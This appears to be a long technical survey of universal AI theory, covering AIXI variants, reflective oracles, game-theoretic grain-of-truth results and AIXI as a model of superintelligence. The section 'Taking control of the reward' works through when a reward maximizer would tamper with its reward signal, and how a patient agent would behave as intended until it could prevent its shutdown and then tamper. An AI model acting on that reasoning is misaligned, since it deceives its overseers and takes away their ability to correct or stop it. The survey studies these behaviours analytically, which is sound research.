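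Work on large games soon shifted to neural networks. By the time Aslanides, Leike and Hutter surveyed the field in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), agents based on these networks had reached superhuman performance in many Atari games and in Go. MC-AIXI-CTW remained a point of comparison for other agents based on the theory.

### Universal agents in a grid

Aslanides and colleagues knew of no earlier non-trivial experiments with AIXI except MC-AIXI-CTW, and of none with its variants. They built a common test for these agents, a square grid with walls and reward dispensers. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move in four directions or stand still. It perceives only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls, so many places look alike, and a dispenser looks like an empty tile. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step onto an empty tile and −10 for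 each collision with a wall. A dispenser gives a reward of 100 with some fixed probability. The best policy is to find the dispenser with the highest probability and stay there.

The agents in these experiments need a small class of hypotheses to be computable. Aslanides and colleagues used one class with a hypothesis for each possible position of a dispenser, with everything else known. In a 10-by-10 grid, this is at most 100 hypotheses, or about 6.6 bits of information. If the dispenser gives a reward with probability 0.75, one reward reveals its position, while an unrewarded visit to a tile divides the odds that the dispenser is there by four. With a second class, the agent estimates the contents of each tile separately, so a reward on one tile gives no information about the others.

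The grid also shows the difference between knowledge-seeking agents that maximize information gain and those that maximize entropy. If the dispenser pays out with probability 0.75, 1,000 visits to it yield 811 bits of entropy, although there were only 6.6 bits of information to gain. AIXI and these agents run the same code with different utility functions, so any difference in their behaviour comes from the utility function.

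Cohen and colleagues used this software in 2019 to compare Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. Each grid had one dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They ran 50 simulations per agent with $\gamma = 0.99$, a planning horizon of six steps and 600 sampled futures per decision. In 10-by-10 grids, the three agents performed about equally well. In 20-by-20 grids, Inq and BayesExp were about equal, and both did better than Thompson sampling.

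Cohen and colleagues attribute this difference to the short planning horizon. If a Thompson sampler draws a hypothesis that places the dispenser more than six moves away, no plan within the horizon brings a reward, so the agent moves at random. From the starting corner, at most 28 tiles are within six moves, which is 28 percent of the smaller grid but 7 percent of the larger one. Inq and BayesExp also value information, so unvisited tiles at the edge of the known area attract them.

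The theorem on Thompson sampling assumes that the agent follows the optimal policy for its hypothesis for a whole effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 459 steps, and the first six carry only about 6 percent of the discount weight. The experiment therefore does not test the theorem, though it does show that information-seeking helps an agent with a weak planner. The ranking also depends on the world. These grids contained no traps. When Cohen and colleagues later added traps to test Mentee, the exploring agents fell into them.

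No experiment of this kind can settle what happens in the limit. An agent that has not tried an action for 100,000 steps may have abandoned it forever or may try it at the next step. The environment in which Orseau proved that AIXI fails can also look ordinary throughout the experiment.

### AIQI against MC-AIXI-CTW

In 2026, *A Model-Free Universal AI* compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW. Both agents use context trees, but AIQI uses its trees to predict its own future reward, so it needs no search. Kim and Lee tested them on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4-by-4 grid, with eight runs each. Given the same computing time, AIQI did better in all three games.

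To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW far less training than it had needed for its original scores. It ran for 10,000 steps in every game, while AIQI ran for 100,000.

| Game | MC-AIXI-CTW in 2026 | For near-optimal play in the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 steps, 200 sampled futures | 10,000 steps, 5,000 sampled futures |
| Kuhn poker | 10,000 steps, 200 sampled futures | 5,000,000 steps, 250 sampled futures |
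| 4-by-4 grid | 10,000 steps, 40 sampled futures | 25,000 steps, 500 sampled futures |

In rock-paper-scissors, the exploration schedule also kept MC-AIXI-CTW acting at random about 95 percent of the time throughout its 5,000-step learning period. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. Their result concerns how much computation planning takes, and does not establish which agent plays better with ample computing time.

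The experiment also departs from the conditions of AIQI's optimality theorem. The proof requires a gap between the horizon $H$ and the spacing $N$ of the recorded returns, but the tested agent had $N = H$. The theorem also requires the agent's models to include the true probabilities of AIQI's returns, and context trees of limited depth may not include them.

### A prior hidden in the reward code

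MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the universal class with context trees, but it still depends on its prior. Before any experience, it treats each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its first estimate of a reward is therefore the midpoint of the range that the reward bits can express, which depends on how the programmer encoded the rewards.

In the tiger game, rewards run from −100 to 10 and are encoded in 7 bits. If code 0 stands for −100, the middle of the code's range is −36.5. Listening always gives −1. If the agent has only listened so far, the trees that treat opening a door as a separate case predict −36.5 for it, and those that ignore the action predict about −1. The average of these predictions is below −1, so an agent that considers only the next reward keeps listening and never corrects its estimate for the doors. The same thing happened with the safe and the risky action, where the weights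 of two hypotheses played the role of the reward code.

In rock-paper-scissors, the code has the opposite effect. Two bits can express four values, so if 0 stands for −1, the middle of the range is 0.5. This is twice the best average any strategy can achieve, so untried moves look attractive.

The published scores do not show these differences, because the agent began by acting almost entirely at random in both games. Forced exploration counteracts a bad prior in these games because the agent can recover from every mistake.

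### Neural networks trained on random programs

A neural network can also learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture without calculating it. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this with Solomonoff's predictor. They ran random programs on a universal machine for a limited time and trained networks, including transformers, to predict the next symbol of the programs' output.

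If 80 percent of the outputs that begin with a string $x$ continue with a 1, a network minimizes its average loss by giving the 1 a probability of 0.8. Without the time limit, the best possible predictions for the outputs of random programs would therefore be Solomonoff's.

Larger networks predicted the universal machine's output better, and some of their ability carried over to other kinds of sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on data from random context trees, for which the CTW algorithm gives the best possible predictions. Nobody can calculate the best possible predictions for a universal machine's output, so it is hard to say how far the networks fall short of them.

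Training also covers only the most probable part of the prior. A particular 30-bit program comes up about once in a billion samples, and a particular 100-bit program practically never. This has little effect on a predictor's average performance, because such programs are equally rare in the test data. But the theorems about AIXI concern every environment in the class, including those that hardly ever appear in a sample.

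The choice of machine would matter more if someone trained an agent in this way. On a dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the environment that punishes every deviation from a fixed policy would supply ten times as many training examples as the ordinary mixture. A network trained to maximize its average reward on these examples would learn to follow that policy wherever it could expect a moderate reward from doing so.

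## Agents whose hypotheses include agents like themselves

AIXI considers only environments that a program can describe, and AIXI itself is incomputable. If two AIXIs play a game in which they see each other's moves, each is part of the other's environment, so both environments are incomputable and lie outside the class the agents consider. On-policy convergence, the guarantee that AIXI's estimate of its own future reward becomes correct, requires the true environment to have positive prior weight, so it does not apply in this game.

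Giving the agent a larger class of environments doesn't solve this by itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. Enlarging the class therefore makes the agent harder to compute too, so it may again fall outside its own class.

### The grain of truth problem

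Game theorists had already run into this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever without knowing each other's strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than ε that way. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players approach an ε-Nash equilibrium if each maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs and those beliefs contain a *grain of truth*. This means that each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

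The condition is easy to meet in small examples such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose at every step to cooperate or defect. In any single step, a player scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some step $t$, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also a strategy of this kind, so both players have a grain of truth.

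Adding one more strategy, tit for tat, can leave a player's best response outside the class. Tit for tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. If the opponent may be playing tit for tat, a player that has defected may do best to cooperate again and see whether the opponent does too. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, because tit for tat never defects first and the others never return to cooperation.

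Adding the missing best reply to the class leads to a loop, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. If player 2 now considers player 1's new strategy possible, player 2's beliefs change, and its best reply may change too. Player 1 must then consider that reply, which may change player 1's own best reply again. To avoid this loop, the class must contain the best replies to beliefs about its own strategies from the start. The class of all strategies meets this condition, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy in it a positive weight.

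### A program that asks about itself

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives a way to avoid the regress. It illustrates the problem with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins otherwise. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is possible, because the loser would have chosen differently. If each tries to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation ever finishes. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, not about programs that use the oracle.

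A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. Let $P_T(1 \mid x)$ and $P_T(0 \mid x)$ be the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 and 0 when it runs with the oracle. In the version of Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, the oracle must obey two rules:

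$$P_T(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is yes}, \qquad P_T(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is no}.$$

If neither rule applies, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of a yes.

The smallest test is a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above $1/2$, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes is wrong because the program then never outputs 1, and always answering no is wrong because the program then always outputs 1. Answering yes with probability 0.7 also fails, because the program then outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle must always answer no when that probability is below $1/2$.

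The oracle must say yes with probability exactly $1/2$. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so neither rule applies and the oracle may answer at random. If the program asks about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle must say yes with probability 0.7. A program can therefore find out its own output probability, but it can't use the oracle to predict which output it will give and then do something else.

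The rules also cover programs that may never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.5 and no for every $p$ above 0.7, but either answer is allowed between these values. In effect, it divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. Environments built with the oracle therefore never end, so the two definitions of value that treat endings differently give the same result for these environments.

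### Choosing an action with the oracle

An agent with two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, can let the oracle choose. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the value of each action, and asks whether this probability exceeds $1/2$. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.6 and $\beta$ 0.5, the probability is 0.55, the oracle says yes, and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly $1/2$ and the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal. The agent never has to detect the tie. With ordinary programs, detecting exact ties is what makes an optimal policy harder to compute than its value.

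When several agents choose in this way, the oracle's random answers become their mixed strategies. In matching pennies, where player 1 wins if the coins match, suppose the oracle makes player 2 choose heads 60 percent of the time. Heads is then strictly better for player 1, so the oracle must make player 1 choose it every time. But then tails is strictly better for player 2, so player 2 would have to choose tails every time, which contradicts the 60 percent assumption. The only consistent answers make both players choose heads with probability $1/2$, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

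Fallenstein and colleagues proved that in every game where the players choose once and simultaneously, their choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their questions satisfy its rules. In this setting, the other players are programs in an agent's environment, so they don't have to be listed separately from the rest of the world, as they do in classical game theory.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

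The oracle's answers determine how every program with access to it behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers are correct. The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some set of answers is correct for the behaviour it produces, but gives no method for finding such a set.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a method that works in the limit. At stage $k$, their algorithm uses only the first $k$ questions on a list of all questions and allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs each program for at most $k$ steps and rejects any table of answers that these runs contradict. If a table passes, the algorithm refines it and adds the next question. If no refinement passes, it goes back and tries another table.

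Each stage has finitely many tables, so the algorithm can return to any given stage only finitely often. It can't run out of tables, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its answers always gives a table that passes. The probability of each answer therefore converges, so some reflective oracle is limit computable.

That result also implies that no single program can use every reflective oracle to decide whether other programs halt. Such a program could use the limit-computable oracle to calculate that oracle's own answers instead of asking for them. It could then calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite. Because this involves no randomness, the oracle would have to give a definite answer about the program, and that answer would be wrong.

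### A class that contains its own best replies

In 2016 Leike and colleagues used the oracle to solve the grain of truth problem for a large class of policies, namely all those that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out. It includes every computable policy. Suppose that the game is computable and that all the other players have policies in the class. Then:

1. A program with the oracle can calculate, to any accuracy, the probabilities of what one player will observe, because it can ask the oracle about the others instead of simulating them.
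2. With bounded rewards and a computable discount, it can calculate the value of each action to any accuracy.
3. It can ask the oracle which action is best.

The player's optimal policy is therefore in the class too. This holds even for a player that doesn't know the others' policies and averages over the whole class, because a suitable mixture over the class is also in the class. If the oracle is limit-computable, all these policies have limit-computable action probabilities.

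The theorem replaces AIXI's class of environments with a different one, which contains every computable environment that never ends and also environments with other agents of the new kind. These agents follow AIXI's decision rule, but Hutter's original agent is still not among its own hypotheses, so the theorem does not show that AIXI can predict another AIXI.

A grain of truth also doesn't ensure that a Bayesian agent explores enough in an unknown game. Leike and colleagues therefore turned to Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs. They proved that in any computable game where all players do this, for every ε above 0, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best reply approaches 1. This holds even if the game doesn't repeat, mistakes are irreversible, and the players don't know that the others exist.

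Agents can approach an equilibrium and still do badly. Two agents that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma are in a Nash equilibrium, and so are two agents in a trap where all rewards are 0. On the Alignment Forum, *attacking the grain of truth problem* calls the 2016 result the most serious attempt at the problem so far, but objects that Thompson sampling gives up many horizons of reward before it converges.

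### Bayesian players in known games

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers Bayesian players who do not explore for exploration's sake. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024) that the 2016 paper neither stated nor proved a fully correct solution for that case. Leike and Taylor, two of the 2016 paper's three authors, also worked on the 2024 paper.

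Wyeth and colleagues construct a grain of truth for every computable *extensive-form game*, a game that unfolds over time and in which each player may see only part of what happens. They also prove convergence for known games that repeat forever. They assume that each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's actions and maximizes expected reward, with a prior that covers all policies in the oracle's class. Play eventually becomes, and remains, almost indistinguishable from that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs, or that the others are Bayesian.

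The result covers only the actual course of play, so a player may still be wrong about how the others would react to a move it never makes. The players also don't aim for an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent has mostly chosen rock will choose paper, although the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random. Such opportunities to exploit an opponent disappear only as both players learn to predict each other.

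Wyeth and colleagues give a more complete proof of the 2016 theorem on Thompson sampling in unknown games. The proof needs prior weights that add up to 1 and that a program can calculate to any accuracy. The usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ don't meet both conditions, so the agent needs a different prior. Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own later actions, had lacked a large class of policies that provably contains its own policy. The oracle's class also supplies one.

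### Why the older impossibility proofs do not apply

John Nachbar had proved that in many repeated games, no class of policies can have all of these properties:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a policy, such as renaming its actions, do not lead out of the class.
- Every player always has a nearly best reply in the class.
- For every policy that randomizes, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomizing policy gives at least some fixed probability.

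The oracle's class lacks the last property. It contains a policy that, at step $t$, queries the oracle about the $t$-th program in a list of all programs and takes the opposite action. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one at some step takes an action that the querying policy never takes at that step.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young objected that if every payoff includes a small random number, two actions will almost never have exactly the same value. Reward-maximizing players then have no reason to randomize, and in matching pennies a player who doesn't randomize can be exploited once the other has learned to predict it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many games, so it cannot include every possible change of payoffs. The oracle can also make two values exactly equal, because it determines how the missing probability of programs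 that never halt is divided, and the players' beliefs include these programs.

The oracle lets the players randomize by keeping their beliefs balanced, but this works only if they all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real agents. They speculate that it might fit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

A shared oracle can determine which equilibrium agents play. When two drivers must each choose a side of the road, "both left" and "both right" are Nash equilibria, and each corresponds to a different reflective oracle. Drivers with the same oracle choose the same side the first time they meet. If one driver's oracle selected left and the other's selected right, each would confidently predict the wrong side. The theorems do not cover how agents without a common oracle would come to agree on one.

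### Predicting oneself together with the world

All the agents so far treat their own policy as separate from the world. In November 2025 Meulemans and colleagues dropped this separation. Their agents have beliefs about *universes*, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its percepts. AIXI takes its actions as given and updates its beliefs only on percepts. The new agent also updates on what it does. If $\sigma$ is a universe and $\xi$ is now the mixture over universes, then after the agent takes action $a$,

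$$w(\sigma \mid h a) = w(\sigma \mid h)\,\frac{\sigma(a \mid h)}{\xi(a \mid h)}.$$

Universes that made the action likely gain weight.

Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a program that may resemble it. Each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, with probability 0.1.

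An agent that learns nothing from its own action expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.5. Cooperating is then worth 0.375 and defecting 0.625, so it defects. If the new agent cooperates, it raises the weight it gives the cooperative universe from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability that the other cooperates rises to 0.82. If it defects, that probability falls to 0.18. For this agent, cooperating is worth 0.615 and defecting 0.385, so it cooperates.

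This way of choosing is called *evidential decision theory*, because the agent treats its own action as evidence about the world and prefers the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, and recommends defecting because the agent's choice doesn't affect the other player's. Philosophers disagree about which is right. Meulemans and colleagues favor evidential reasoning for agents that are part of their world, and argue that such agents are often similar to one another, for instance when several AI systems are copies of one base model.

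A Solomonoff prior over universes has also been proved to always contain some information linking the agents. Describing a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit agent takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing one with two unrelated agents of that length takes about 2,000, so it gets far less weight. But there are very many possible unrelated agents, and their weights add up. If "run the same program again" takes 10 bits, the universe with the copy starts with only about a thousandth of the weight available to all possible second agents. The theorem guarantees a positive link between the agents, but the link may be too weak to make them cooperate.

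The convergence theorem assumes a grain of truth, which here means that each agent gives positive weight to the true universe, including its own behaviour. The agents then approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best reply to its own beliefs. These include beliefs about what would follow from acting differently, which may go untested. For example, an agent that always cooperates gets no evidence about what would happen if it defected. The agents approach an equilibrium based on their actual similarity only under further conditions.

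To show that the assumption can be met, Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor. Its hypotheses include all computable universes and also universes with agents that use the same predictor. They prove that it exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

### A world that can change the agent

These constructions let an agent hold consistent beliefs about agents as powerful as itself. A physical agent also faces the problem that the world can damage or reprogram the hardware that chooses its actions.

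A robot earns 0.7 at every step on a safe road. A shortcut through a strong magnetic field gives a reward of 1 now and leads to a road where a good driver earns 0.8 at every step. But the field alters the robot's processor so that it drives in circles and earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortcut's true value is 0.1. AIXI's formula, however, calculates value as if the agent will choose the best action at every later step, which gives the shortcut a value of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$. AIXI can avoid the mistake only by giving enough weight to environments in which its actions have no effect after the field.

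Suppose weaker fields have already made the robot drive in circles for a few steps. AIXI updates its beliefs on the rewards it lost, but not on its odd choice of actions, because it never treats its own actions as evidence. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn that it drives badly after passing a field. If it also averages over its predicted later actions, as Self-AIXI does, instead of assuming it will take the best ones, it would give the shortcut a low value.

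Self-prediction therefore helps an agent foresee such damage, but the convergence theorems do not cover what happens afterwards. They assume that every agent keeps choosing by its own rule forever, which a robot with an altered processor does not do. In addition, programs in the environment can query the reflective oracle but cannot change its answers or switch it off.

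## AIXI as a model of superintelligence

Nobody can build AIXI, but researchers still use it to reason about machines far more capable than people. Some treat it as the upper limit of intelligence, and others use it to predict how very capable agents would behave. Critics argue that AIXI is the wrong ideal, because it is not part of the world it acts in or because it pursues only reward.

### The upper limit of intelligence

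*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter and Legg, ranks machines by their Legg-Hutter intelligence. On this scale, human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. AIXI is at the top of the scale as "the strongest known theoretical upper bound for machine intelligence", which increasingly powerful ASIs could approach but never reach.

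The argument for studying AIXI as a limit is that today's systems may be a poor guide to superintelligence, while an upper bound applies to any machine design. Because AIXI learns from scratch, it should be compared with the method that trains a language model rather than with the trained model. A specialized method may still beat AIXI on a given set of benchmarks, but AIXI must eventually do better as the set grows to cover more and more computable tasks.

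For any chosen universal machine, AIXI has the highest average score by definition, so the theorems support treating it as an upper bound on intelligence relative to that machine. Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory but grant that it "may still serve as a gold standard for AI". However, the AIXI for one machine can score close to zero on another, so the theorems don't give an upper bound on intelligence that is independent of the machine.

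In 2012 Hutter made the stronger claim that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and "likely better so than any other unbiased agent". Bandit problems are learnable, but a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling a poor arm forever. The claim can hold only if "unbiased" rules out such priors, and nobody has found a definition that rules them out.

Even on a fixed machine, the bound hardly limits what a rival agent can achieve in a single world with a small weight, because tiny losses in simpler worlds can balance a large gain there. The limit tightens as AIXI learns. If our world's updated weight reaches 0.5, and the rival would earn 0.5 more here from then on, the rival's weighted losses in other worlds must add up to at least 0.25. But AIXI may never get the evidence needed to raise the weight that far, because it leaves some actions untried.

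*From AGI to ASI* concedes that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggests training an approximate universal agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Cole Wyeth, a coauthor of the paper, similarly notes in a forum post, *responses to all criticisms of aixi* (2025), that a suitable history of interaction can correct AIXI's misconceptions even if AIXI would not have produced that history itself. For example, a single recorded deviation that brought a reward would refute the dogmatic prior's threat of hell. But for training of any fixed length, some universal prior threatens hell only for deviations made after the training ends.

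### Taking control of the reward

An agent that only maximizes reward may get more of it by taking over whatever delivers the reward than by doing what its designers wanted. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews arguments that AIXI would seek "arbitrary power, including over us" for this purpose. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *AI Magazine* that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with its reward.

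Suppose a supervisor rates the agent's work and types the rating into a computer, which passes it on as the reward. One hypothesis is that the reward depends on the supervisor's opinion, and another is that it depends on the number in the computer. Both have predicted every reward so far. Honest work earns 0.7 per step. If the number is what counts, changing it brings a reward of 1 from that step on. If the opinion counts, the attempt costs one step's reward, and the agent goes back to work. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a probability $p$ that the number counts, tampering is worth

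$$p + (1-p)\times 0.9 \times 0.7,$$

which exceeds 0.7 if $p$ is above about 0.19. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold falls to about 0.023.

The prediction therefore depends on the prior. With only these two hypotheses and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent tampers if the program for the number is five bits longer than the program for the opinion, but not if it is six bits longer. Cohen, in *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*, agrees that much depends on how "natural" the intended goal is compared with the goal of maximizing reward. For AIXI, a natural hypothesis is one with a short program. A prior that is dogmatic about honest work would prevent tampering.

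The prediction of tampering is stronger for agents that explore more. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent that earns only 0.7 per step must keep trying every available plan, so it will eventually tamper, whatever its prior, if it keeps getting the opportunity.

The agent also has a reason to seek power, because somebody might undo the change. Suppose that after tampering, the agent has a 1 percent chance at every step of being shut down permanently. Tampering is then worth about 0.91 with $\gamma = 0.9$, but only about 0.09 with $\gamma = 0.999$. The more patient agent would therefore work as intended until it could prevent a shutdown, and then tamper.

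Cohen and colleagues also describe a variant of AIXI that learns not to seek such power. Like Mentee, it learns from a human mentor whom it consults less and less often. Under one further formal assumption, which they examine empirically, it eventually learns that interfering with the outside world will not affect its reward. A reward-maximizing agent may therefore have no motive to take control if its designers arrange its situation suitably.

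### Problems of self-reference

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have used AIXI to find problems that remain even with unlimited computing power. Nate Soares argued that AIXI could not learn to bargain with someone who can read its code. For instance, it would place no value on running a certain program internally just to prove that it will keep a promise. A 2016 Open Philanthropy document on MIRI's research describes reflective reasoning as a case where "even highly general formalisms like AIXI aren't applicable".

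These limits follow from the definition of AIXI's environments, so they hold for every universal prior. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) states that, under this definition, AIXI's expected reward for a decision cannot depend on how likely AIXI thought it was to make that decision. An impossibility theorem in the paper therefore does not apply to AIXI, because the proof uses a world that gives a low reward for any choice the agent was likely to make.

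AIXI's behavior in such cases is less certain. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An AIXI that is sure its choice cannot change the contents takes both boxes. If the game repeats with a perfect predictor and AIXI has tried both choices, its history fits a simple environment in which the choice determines what is in the closed box, so it may learn to take only that box. If its prior keeps it from ever trying this, it will go on taking both.

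Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued that another superintelligence could exploit an agent with AIXI's decision theory, perhaps by making threats and demanding bribes. Wyeth answers that a superintelligent agent could foresee this and keep its code secret, or build a successor without the weakness. He adds that Soares's objection applies only to approximations such as AIXI*tl*, because AIXI itself is incomputable and has no code to read. People would also do badly at a task that depended on what others saw inside them, for instance if a doctor agreed to treat them only if a brain scan showed a certain pattern. An approximation could gain some control over what others see in its code by treating some of its own computations as actions.

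Wyeth concedes Soares's further point that AIXI does not model an agent that improves itself, since an optimal agent has no need to improve. Wyeth would like to see a proof that direct approximations of AIXI cannot improve themselves, and to know what minimal changes would allow them to.

Wyeth answers the general complaint that AIXI stands outside its world by arguing that people thought of themselves in much the same way for thousands of years and still discovered neuroscience. Evolution protected them by other means, such as pain. Standard language model training does not address the problem either, though many people expect it to lead to AGI. Wyeth thinks "some embarrassingly small modification" of AIXI may be enough. The analogy with people makes this plausible, but the existing theorems on embedded agents do not cover an agent whose hardware the world can alter.

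### Physics and simulated worlds

One of Paul Christiano's objections to AIXI is that a physical AIXI would discover that its computer produces its actions. It would then conclude that its choices have no effect, and base its decisions on far-fetched scenarios in which they do.

Wyeth replies that AIXI's hypotheses receive the actions as input and gain no weight for predicting them. As long as the agent's body does what the agent chose, the agent's own record of its choices is the simplest explanation. He adds that hypotheses in which actions have no effect should cancel out. If these hypotheses have 90 percent of the weight and give every action a value of 0.5, they add 0.45 to each action's value and leave the ranking unchanged. This does not fully answer Christiano, because the remaining 10 percent then determines the ranking, and he worried that it would consist of far-fetched scenarios.

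Christiano's other objection is that some short programs describe universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might simulate worlds like ours and interfere at chosen moments to influence anyone who predicts with the universal prior. A commenter on Wyeth's post argues that specifying such a simulation takes about as many bits as specifying the real planet, since both universes can have the same laws. A trillion simulations would then outweigh the real planet by nearly a thousand to one, even if each took 30 more bits to specify.

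Wyeth first thought the argument weak, partly because different simulators would interfere in different directions. He now finds it plausible, but considers it a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration. He complains that nobody has proved a theorem either way.

### Imitation instead of reward

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) calls reward maximization "a historically contingent modeling choice". People learn much of their behaviour from others, often without an explicit reward, as when a child learns to apologize or a driver learns to merge into traffic.

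Ortega's agent uses a universal mixture over programs that generate both sides of an interaction, the actions as well as the observations. After each observation $o_k$, it updates the weight of a program $p$ by

$$w(p \mid h_{<k}a_k o_k) \;\propto\; w(p \mid h_{<k})\,\nu_p(o_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

The agent does not treat its own actions as evidence, because a program would then gain weight merely for predicting what the agent was going to do. (The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues do update on their actions.) The agent acts by predicting what should come next and sampling from that prediction.

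For example, the world shows the agent a series of questions. After each question, a coin flip decides whether the world writes the answer or the agent must. The agent commits to its answer before it can tell which of them will write, so the questions it has to answer are a fair sample. Its errors as a predictor are bounded, and the bound carries over to its actions. If the correct answers are deterministic and the agent must answer with probability $\rho$, its expected total number of mistakes is at most

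$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

If the world has a 100-bit program, this is about 69 mistakes at $\rho = 1/2$ and about 624 at $\rho = 0.9$. At $\rho = 1/2$, switching to another universal machine with a 10-bit translator adds at most about seven mistakes. AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

The bound can fail if the world answers the easy questions and leaves the hard ones to the agent, or if the agent can tell in advance when it will have to answer. Ortega also states that his results guarantee neither the highest reward nor safety. The agent can learn to imitate any computable behaviour, including reward maximization, and it converges to what the world would have written, whether or not that is good. His proposal is therefore an alternative account of how an agent acquires its purposes and sets no upper limit on what an agent can achieve.

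Commenters on Wyeth's post also object to AIXI's use of reward. One wants a machine to ask what people would want it to do now, instead of caring directly about future rewards. The reply is that the reward signal is "a product of its time" and that AIXI can use other utility functions. Choosing one that matches human values would still be roughly as hard as the whole alignment problem.

### Where the positions part

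Researchers disagree about whether a prior needs an objective justification. *From AGI to ASI* calls the universal prior "not an arbitrary choice" and says that it follows from first principles. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) derives an agent like AIXI from principles of rational choice, but these require only that the agent assign some probabilities to the computable environments and maximize expected reward, so AIXI's weights, $2^{-K(\nu)}$, are one choice among many. Wyeth accepts that the choice of universal machine encodes some knowledge, and he considers AIXI's refusal to explore when it judges the risk too high "a reasonable feature not a bug". His position is enough for modeling an agent with given beliefs, but defining a single scale of intelligence requires a reason to prefer one machine to the others.

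People also disagree about whether an ideal must be approximable. It need not be if it serves only as an upper bound. *From AGI to ASI* compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not tell an engineer how to build an engine. Predicting what real machines will do takes more than an upper bound, because their computing power is limited. Abram Demski objects that Solomonoff induction ignores uncertainty about the results of unfinished computations. Wyeth thinks Demski is probably right, but doubts that understanding early superintelligences will require knowing how they cope with limited computing power.

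Another commenter pointed out that a result about AIXI needs a further theorem before it applies to an approximation. That step is easy in the supervisor example, where an approximation only has to estimate the two values well enough to tell which is higher. But under the prior that makes AIXI solve the halting problem, every computable agent performs much worse than AIXI after some histories, so predicting its choices there from AIXI's would give the wrong answer.

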